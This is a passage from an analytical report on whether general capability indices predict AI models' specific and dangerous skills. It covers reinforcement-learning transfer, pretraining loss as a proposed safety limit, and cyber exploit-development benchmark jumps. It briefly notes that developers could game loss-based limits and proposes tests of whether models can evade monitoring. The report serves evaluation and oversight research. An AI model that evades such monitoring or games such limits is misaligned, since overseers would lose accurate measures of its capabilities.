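The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. With the first component removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. The same pairs stood out when Krakauer instead subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each test's scores, a method that doesn't force any correlations to be negative. All ten correlations then stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

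There may therefore be a real division between hard reasoning and routine problem-solving. The apparent division could also be a side effect of difficulty, since GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier tests and models approached the maximum scores on them earlier. These figures pool models from all periods, so they can't show that the division is getting deeper.

### Are reasoning models harder to predict?

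Krakauer rescales the scores within each period, so the first component's share can fall just because models have become more alike in general ability. Evaluators need to know whether the residuals themselves have grown.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos come closest to measuring this. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, so about three-quarters of the possible scores were missing. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from all the remaining scores, using each model's general level, each benchmark's difficulty and two further factors. The median error was 4.6 percentage points.

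Predictions were significantly more accurate for the 51 reasoning models in the dataset than for the 31 others, and for higher-scoring models in general. If reinforcement learning had made models' profiles more erratic, one might have expected predictions to be less accurate for reasoning models. The median error was 4.4 points on an updated dataset from August 2026, which covered 129 models and 253 benchmarks, so there is no sign that the errors are growing.

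There are several reasons not to take much comfort from this:

- **Ceilings again.** The errors are in percentage points, and strong models often score near 100%, where there is little room for a large error.
- **One comparison at a time.** Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger than the others, and the analysis doesn't separate these differences.
- **Help from similar tests.** If a developer trained a model heavily on programming, its known programming scores would help to predict the hidden ones. An evaluator with only a general index would have no such help, and nor would one who had to judge a skill that no similar benchmark covers.

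The typical error can also hide some very bad predictions. Errors varied about 40-fold between models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their method can't make reliable predictions for a model whose profile is unlike any other in the data. A model with unusual training would have such a profile.

One of their experiments suggests that data from older models become less useful for predicting the scores of new ones. They sorted the models into thirds by release date, then predicted the newest third's scores from either the oldest or the middle third, using three known scores for each new model. Predictions from the middle third were significantly better. This fits the worry about the second premise of the general-ability assumption, that a new model must be enough like the old ones for the same relation to hold. But companies also report newer models' scores on different benchmarks, so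 the oldest models may simply have had fewer tests in common with the newest.

Other recent analyses measure how fast models are improving, which doesn't show whether the general factor is weakening. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Residuals could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same over that period. In a related analysis, Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. If so, reasoning models should do worse on those tasks than their index scores predict, but Epoch AI didn't test this.

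*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a single capability score for each of hundreds of models, but leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several. Such tests are rare because models have scores on different benchmarks, which leaves too many gaps in the table of correlations between residuals for factor analysis.

None of this work can answer the question. Nobody seems to have tracked residuals on a fixed set of hard tests over time, or compared reasoning models with other models of the same age and general ability.

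### A test that could settle it

A convincing study would compare models released within a few months of one another, so that general progress couldn't create correlations between unrelated skills. It would also have to control for each model's size, which Kearns found explains part of the correlation between tests, and for who made the model. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed, differences between contributors explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than model architecture did.

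A good study of whether the general factor is weakening would give every model the same tests under the same conditions, and no model would score close to 0% or 100% on any of them. The tests would need many questions, because measurement error inflates the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted scores). On a test with 200 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the residuals on that test have an SD of 5 points, the true spread of skill around the prediction has an SD of only about 3.5 points.

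The hardest part would be measuring general ability equally fairly for models with a little reinforcement learning and models with a lot. Suppose an index is the average of ten tests, and each test score normally rises by one point when the index does. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to raise a model's scores on five of the tests by 10 points, and the other five don't change, the index rises by 5 points. The model then seems 5 points better than predicted on the trained tests and 5 points worse on the rest, so the analysis shows only half of the real gain on the trained tests and a false loss on the others.

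Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. They need measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. For AI models, researchers could measure general ability with tests that developers probably haven't trained on. They could use a reference group of models to estimate how scores on each of the other tests depend on that ability, then keep those estimates fixed when they evaluate models with more reinforcement learning. But as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they would need the developers' help to choose the tests.

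Researchers could then calculate how much each model's residuals vary across the tests, subtract the part due to measurement error, and fit an equation such as:

log(v) = a + b × amount + c × breadth + d × amount × breadth + controls

Here v is the remaining variance of a model's residuals. Amount is the computing power used for its reinforcement learning, on a logarithmic scale, and breadth is how many more kinds of task that training covered than the narrowest programme in the study. The controls include size, developer and general ability. We should expect b to be positive if narrow reinforcement learning makes models less predictable, and d to be negative if broader training reduces the problem. If both estimates were close to zero, with small margins of error, that would be good evidence that the general-ability assumption still holds despite the change in training.

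The study should also record the direction of each residual, because evaluators can adjust for a shift that all heavily trained models share but not for variation between models that appear to have had similar training.

Such a study would need many more models than Krakauer had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the residual SD on one test, researchers would need about 17 models with little reinforcement learning and 17 with a lot. For a 50% increase, they would need about 50 of each. Using many tests would reduce these numbers, but only if the residuals on different tests were largely independent.

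Comparing versions of the same model would be more efficient because they share the same pretraining. *SkillEval* (2026) did this for an earlier kind of post-training, using 81 pairs of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. On average, estimated skill was more than 0.01 higher in the trained versions for 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower for 36. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training because the researchers didn't control how each developer did it. A developer could save copies of one model at several points during reinforcement learning, then repeat the training from the same pretrained model with a broader or narrower set of tasks.

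## Does reinforcement learning raise general ability or only the trained skills?

Reinforcement learning usually improves some skills that the training did not cover, but unevenly. In experiments on small open models, training on mathematics alone also improved science and programming, while some logic puzzles barely improved until models trained on them directly. The leading companies train on far more kinds of task and publish little about it, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' progress comes from training on one skill improving another.

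### How one update works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes whatever a model did in its successful attempts more likely. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, give settings that are fairly typical. One update goes like this:

1. The model gets 512 questions and writes 16 answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
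2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known solution. For programming, it runs the code, which has to pass every test.
3. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same question.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. A limit known as clipping keeps any one update from changing these probabilities too much.

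The comparison in step 3 gives each answer a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

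RLVR therefore can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces. A model that solves a question once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.2%. Cheng and colleagues removed questions that a strong model never solved in 16 attempts and those that a weak model solved at least 15 times.

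The reward doesn't identify which part of an answer made it correct, so an update reinforces the whole answer. Some parts, such as a formula for the area of a triangle, may help only with similar questions, while a habit of checking each step could help with almost anything. The model also uses the same parameters for all tasks, so an update from a mathematics problem can improve or worsen its answers to questions about biology.

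### Does training draw out old skills or teach new ones?

Since RLVR starts from answers that the model can already write, many researchers think it mostly draws out skills from pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Pachocki similarly thinks that most techniques harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Others think RLVR can teach a model new skills.

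*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the two accounts by giving models many attempts at each question and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Models trained with RLVR did better on a single attempt, but the pretrained models they came from did better when k was large. The pretrained models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. The paper concluded that pretraining limits what RLVR can achieve, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers can add new ways of reasoning.

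If training concentrates a model's answers, the model can score higher with one attempt per question but lower with many. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two questions 10% of the time. After RLVR, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per question, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

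Success after a huge number of attempts is weak evidence of a skill. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can get some right by luck.

The results also vary with the model and the task. Cheng and colleagues found the same crossover on AIME at 64 attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model, but with 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, training helped models of both sizes even with many attempts. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that RLVR can teach skills that pretraining covers poorly.

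The difference between drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one may be one of degree. Suppose a task has three steps, and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so RLVR on that task would rarely have a success to reinforce. If training on easier tasks raised the success rate for each step to 50%, the model would complete the task about once in eight attempts, and 16 attempts would usually include a success. The pretrained model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the trained model has learned to do something new.

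The two accounts lead to different expectations about how jagged a model's abilities will be compared with other models'. If RLVR only draws out existing skills, pretraining limits what a model can become good at. Companies pretrain on broadly similar text, so one company's model should rarely have a skill that another's couldn't reach with a little more training. If RLVR can teach new skills, a model's strengths can depend on which tasks its developer chose, and older models would be a poor guide to those strengths.

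The view that reinforcement learning only draws out skills a model already has offers evaluators limited reassurance. A company could draw out one skill and leave the rest unchanged. A model that found working exploits in 1 of 100 attempts before training and 90 of 100 afterwards would be much more dangerous, even if it had learned nothing new.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on nothing but mathematics problems. One copy had RLVR. Another learned by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) from worked solutions that a larger model had written. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

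| Test | Before training | Imitation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

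RLVR raised every score. Science scores rose by 15 points and programming scores by 11, although the model had trained on neither. Scores on medical questions and instruction following barely rose. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the model had learned to reason more carefully, since careful reasoning helps less when a question depends on knowing a fact.

Pretrained models have had little practice at giving answers in the form a test requires, so some of the apparent transfer may come from learning that form. This model's planning score rose from 10.7% before training to above 65% with either method, and learning how to present its answers may explain most of that gain.

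The planning test also has a big effect on Huan and colleagues' transfer index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the RLVR model's index is about 80%. Because its planning score started so low, the relative gain on that test was over 500%. Without the planning test, the index is only about 15%.

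Imitation was much worse for the skills that the training left out. Instruction following fell by 27 points and programming by 8, a loss that researchers call forgetting. Yet the imitation model's average across all 12 tests rose by about 4 points. An evaluator who looked only at that average would have thought that little had happened, even though changes in individual scores ranged from −33 to +58 points.

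The model may still have the knowledge behind these scores. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up information, its score dropped from 35.7% to 2.3%. The test normally asks for a yes or no, so guessing would get about half the answers right. A score near zero suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the required form.

RLVR probably causes less forgetting than imitation because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give, so training doesn't have to change it as much. Huan and colleagues found that RLVR shifted the model's internal activity and word choice less than imitation did. In mathematics, RLVR mostly changed the use of logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

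They also tested more than 20 reasoning models trained by others. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas, but those trained with reinforcement learning did so more than those trained by imitation. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause.

### Which subjects help each other?

Cheng and colleagues compared six kinds of training task: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They trained a separate copy of a pretrained model on 3,000 examples of each kind, and another copy on all 18,000 examples. They found similar patterns in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

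The model improved at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on other subjects, but its performance on logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only when it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the pretraining data contained far more text about the first three subjects.

Test difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Training in other subjects raised scores on the easier mathematics tests but raised AIME scores much less, and scores barely changed on the tests where they started lowest. The results may also slightly overstate transfer, because the researchers kept whichever version of each model had the best average across all the test tasks.

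The copy that trained on everything did about as well in each subject as the specialist, and sometimes better. It had the same 3,000 examples from that subject plus 15,000 from other subjects, so the extra examples at least did no harm. Models that trained only on the harder mathematics problems scored higher on AIME than those that trained on the full range (21.7% compared with 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval, a programming test (73.1% compared with 82.3%). A developer that seeks the best possible result in one subject may therefore get a narrower model.

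*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on specialist models trained in four areas, with a statistical guarantee of how well each would do in the other three. The guarantee was better than the pretrained model's in nine of the 12 combinations. Training on mathematics helped in all three other areas, and general reasoning gained from every other kind of training. But mathematics was the hardest area to improve by training on another, the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures, but their disagreement is a good reason not to assume that one model's transfer pattern will hold for another.

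Developers can also choose training tasks for their effects on other skills. The method in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly picks which subject to train on next, favouring subjects in which the model is still learning and whose updates are likely to help with other subjects. If companies widely adopted similar methods, models' skills would rise together more than they do now, and general scores would better predict untested skills.

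A model can improve at mathematics and programming without training on either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the questions and the source of the rewards separately. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second AI model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. This fits the idea that training draws out skills the model already has. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training with a checker that only marked answers right or wrong soon stopped improving open-ended answers.

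An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's programming ability is unchanged just because the developer didn't train that skill. However, the models in that study answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so the study doesn't cover tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a computer system.

### Improvement from random rewards

In a 2025 experiment, Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, and made some of them worse. Most of the gain also disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

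The model's training data may have included the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random rewards shift the model from reasoning towards recalling stored answers.

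Another explanation is that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, which works well for mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are. According to the paper, its training questions were probably new to Qwen2.5-Math, but the model may still have seen the test questions before.

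A third possibility is that the score before training understated the model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the pretrained Qwen models did much worse with the official chat format, and that the model's accuracy before training had probably been underestimated. A version already trained to follow instructions gained very little from RLVR. Part of the original improvement may therefore have come from the model getting used to the format.

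Contamination and formatting don't seem to explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random text instead of real questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models. The paper suggests that the instruction prompts useful behaviour the model already has, and that even random updates can make this behaviour more reliable.

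These experiments raise two problems for evaluators. A large gain on an old benchmark may reflect little change in ability, so a general score that includes such benchmarks can be too high. A low score can also mislead if a short training run, even one with useless rewards, would bring out a skill the model nearly has.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal scores

The experiments above used small models and short training runs. For the largest models, the best public evidence comes from the pretraining loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

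Raschka explains that researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token (a word or part of a word), then averaging the results. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 40%, compared with about 42% for GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876.

OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, and GPT-4o scored 127, although the two had almost the same loss. o3 also outscored GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. Similarly, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the score rose by about 10 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the loss stayed at 0.279.

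*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The figures can't separate its effect from that of other post-training changes, or of the extra computation o3 uses to work through problems at length. But pretraining loss clearly did not predict most of the improvement. Someone who knew only GPT-4o's score and the two models' losses would have underestimated o3's score by about 22 points.

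Loss did much better as a guide to Anthropic's 2026 models. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them, including three that Anthropic had not released:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
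| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and index score correlate at about −0.95 in this table, and a straight line predicts every score to within 3 points. Both improved over time, so the correlation doesn't prove that better pretraining raised the scores. Still, it suggests that loss predicts general ability well while a company's post-training changes only gradually. Loss failed as a predictor during the shift to reasoning models, when post-training changed a great deal. The second premise of the general-ability assumption, that a new model is enough like the old ones, can also fail when post-training changes that much.

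The relation between pretraining loss and scores on the Epoch index also changed when pretraining progress sped up. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. 机器之心 reports that the index scores did not accelerate to the same extent.

OpenAI measured this loss on a small sample of code from its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with older models but shouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

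Training computation is an even less direct guide to general ability. 机器之心 points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer.

None of this shows whether reinforcement learning produces broad ability. An index made from many benchmarks would rise if training on a few subjects improved all the others (the "deep" reading), but it would also rise if the developer trained the model on tasks resembling each benchmark (the "contingent" reading). Telling these apart requires comparing gains on benchmarks that resemble the training tasks with gains on benchmarks that don't, and only the developer knows which are which.

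### Should safety limits depend on loss?

Pachocki proposed limits based partly on loss because he thinks surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and admits that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. An advantage of loss is that a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and without knowing which skills to test.

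Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for forecasting but objects to using it as a limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan argues that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum. Evaluators need a maximum to rule out a dangerous skill. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

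机器之心 explains that developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the final phase of pretraining or measuring loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer wouldn't lose business. But it would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results to score badly on a capability index. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token.

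Kaplan still objects that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to give smaller pretrained models much more reinforcement learning. Such models would be the least like those that evaluators already know. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would detect broad gains from reinforcement learning, but it could miss a large gain in a skill that few of its benchmarks cover.

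### Are the gains narrow?

Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning is very inefficient because each attempt gives the model so little information. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens to get it. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. At GPT-4o's loss, a text of 8,000 tokens contains about 10,000 bits that the model failed to predict. If a model learns so little from each attempt, reinforcement learning might be practical only for a limited number of valuable tasks.

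Some commentators go further and think that pretraining gives models wide knowledge but only weak general reasoning, and that RLVR adds strong reasoning only on the topics it covers. Outside those topics, a model would fall back to roughly the level it had after pretraining. Its jaggedness, compared with people or other models, would then depend largely on which tasks its developer trained it on.

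A small amount of information can still have broad effects. A few bits might be enough to strengthen a habit of checking each step, and the experiments with random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 from rewards that contained no information about correctness. But the low information rate makes it unlikely that a model learns many new facts from RLVR.

Better habits would matter most on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a five-step task about 77% of the time and a 50-step task only 8% of the time. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, those rates rise to 95% and 61%. A general improvement could therefore look modest on benchmarks with short questions but greatly improve the model's performance on long projects, including harmful ones.

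Cheng and colleagues' final models are some of the best public evidence on whether varied training leads to general ability. They trained Guru-7B on the full set of six subjects, about 92,000 examples, and compared it with two models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics. All three started from the same pretrained model. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Guru | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
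|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| Zebra puzzles | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| Mixed new questions (LiveBench) | 18.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 |

Guru averaged 43.3% across 17 tests, and the better of the two mathematics models averaged 35.4%. But 15 of those tests came from subjects that Guru had trained on. Its biggest lead was on zebra puzzles, which were part of its training. The two mathematics models had learned almost nothing that helped with these puzzles.

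The benefit of varied training is much less clear on IFEval and LiveBench, which were outside the six subjects. Guru was about level with SimpleRL on IFEval and a few points ahead on LiveBench. A fourth model, General Reasoner, scored higher than Guru on both tests, although it was trained on a narrower range of mostly scientific and technical questions. Guru's higher average therefore mostly reflected skill in the subjects it was trained on.

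Results from the larger models support the idea that varied training generalises a little more strongly. With 32 billion parameters, Guru scored 34.3% on LiveBench, while the two mathematics models scored 28.8% and 28.3%. On IFEval, Guru was level with SimpleRL and 17 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero. Different teams trained these models with different data and methods, so variety may not explain Guru's lead. The leading companies could run a cleaner comparison on much larger models by leaving one subject out of training and measuring how much the models still improved at it, but they don't seem to have published one.

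## Do dangerous skills follow general scores in practice?

Models that score higher on general benchmarks usually have more of the dangerous skills, but some skills follow general scores much more closely than others. Hazardous knowledge of biology has followed them closely, while skill at exploiting software flaws seems to have jumped months ahead of them at least once. Post-training can also make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one. Evaluators rarely give many models the same test of a dangerous skill, so several of the best comparisons involve only two or three models.

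### An index of cyber skill

Cybersecurity has by far the most data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, the Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general index.

Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in several kinds of software. Other benchmarks are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must take over in a series of steps. Only one of the about fifteen benchmarks is explicitly about defence.

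The scores come from many organisations, which tested models in different ways. Most scores count only a model's first attempt at each task, but some of OpenAI's count a task as solved if any of 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. Some tasks seem impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimated that a model could fully exploit only 60 to 70% of its flaws, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. The results barely change if the maximum is set at any level from 50% up.

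The best Cyber-ECI scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

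The jump was clearest in exploit development. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and no public benchmark for it is still hard enough to test the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given partner companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use, so the companies may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. In curl, heavily audited software already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was much better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but its advantage at finding them is uncertain.

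### Was the jump bigger in cyber than in general ability?

Mythos Preview was also above trend in general ability. In its safety document for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the AECI, the company's own capability index. That trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about 5 months ahead (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years), which is within the 3-to-13-month interval for cyber skill. On these figures alone, general ability could account for the whole cyber jump.

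However, the two estimates use different baselines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Epoch AI compared it with the best models from every company. If Anthropic had been behind its competitors, a model could be far ahead of Anthropic's own trend and still close to the trend for the whole field.

*How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, used Anthropic's published benchmark results to estimate what Mythos Preview would have scored on Epoch AI's public index. The estimate put the model about 1 month ahead of the trend for all companies, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one doubtful benchmark and adding a few others raised the estimated lead to 2 months (0.3 to 4.5).

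Measured against the same baseline, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead in cyber and only 1 or 2 months ahead in general ability. The ranges overlap a little. If they are all 90% intervals with independent errors, there is around a 1 in 20 chance that the model's real lead was no bigger in cyber than in general ability.

The same analysis complicates this conclusion, because it found almost no cyber jump to explain. It put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend in cyber and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead, and described the two models as essentially tied. Epoch AI says people reached that view because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws, as its strongest evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already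 reached the highest score CyberGym allows.

Epoch AI's estimate seems more reliable because it includes harder tests that appeared later. But much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other tests, so an index with fewer tests of exploit development might have shown a smaller jump.

Months are also an awkward unit for this comparison, because a month's progress in cyber may not be the same amount of skill as a month's progress in general ability. A better check would plot each model's Cyber-ECI against its general index, fit a line to the points, and measure each model's distance from that line. The general-ability assumption holds only if these distances, called residuals, are small.

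### Early and finished versions of Mythos Preview

The two versions of Mythos Preview also let us compare cyber and general ability. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 on the Cyber-ECI, about 3 months ahead of trend. The finished April version was about 7 months ahead, a gain of roughly 4 months of cyber progress.

Anthropic gave no AECI score for the early version, but METR measured its time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the early version could complete tasks that would take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* predicts 2.2 hours for Opus 4.7 and 4.6 hours for the finished April version of Mythos Preview. On a logarithmic scale, the early version's horizon is a little under halfway from the first prediction to the second.

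By Anthropic's figures, those two models are about 4.5 AECI points apart. If time horizons follow the AECI exactly, the early version was about 2.4 points below the finished one, or 2 months of Anthropic's usual progress.

This suggests that the later changes improved cyber skill by 4 months and general ability by only 2. But the calculation combines one measured horizon with two predicted ones, and the two trends again cover different sets of companies. A moderate error in any of these figures could remove the difference.

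### What changed when only post-training changed

Two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3, give cleaner evidence about training. According to Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3, both models use the same pretrained base, and every improvement in GLM-5.3 comes from post-training. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training.

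Percentage points would make the tests hard to compare, since a model that already scores 81% has less room to improve than one that scores 5%. Odds are fairer. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 75% means 3 to 1, so that gain multiplies the odds by three. These are some of Z.ai's results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
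| Exploit development (ExploitGym, six hours) | 4.5% | 15.0% | 3.7 |
| Known software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 3.0) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| Expert questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |

Scores on the expert questions improved only modestly, so an evaluator who tracked nothing else would have missed the large improvement in exploit development. Someone who also tracked difficult programming tests would have been much less surprised by it, because the gain on Terminal Bench 3.0 was even larger.

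Some of this improvement was probably specific to programming and cyber tasks. In Epoch AI's formula, the log-odds rise by the gain in general ability times the benchmark's slope. They rose about four times as much on ExploitBench as on Humanity's Last Exam, so a single rise in general ability could explain both gains only if ExploitBench's slope were about four times as steep. The two example benchmarks that Epoch AI uses to explain the formula differ in slope by a factor of only 2.6, although other benchmarks' slopes may differ more.

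Z.ai tested its own model, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large gain. It judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The jump came partly from direct training. According to Bitdoze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a third-party summary, Z.ai had added vulnerability discovery to the training tasks. But Z.ai reports the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation. If the training covered only discovery, some of the improvement carried over to a related and more dangerous skill, apparently more than Z.ai expected.

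### Science scores that match and cyber scores that don't

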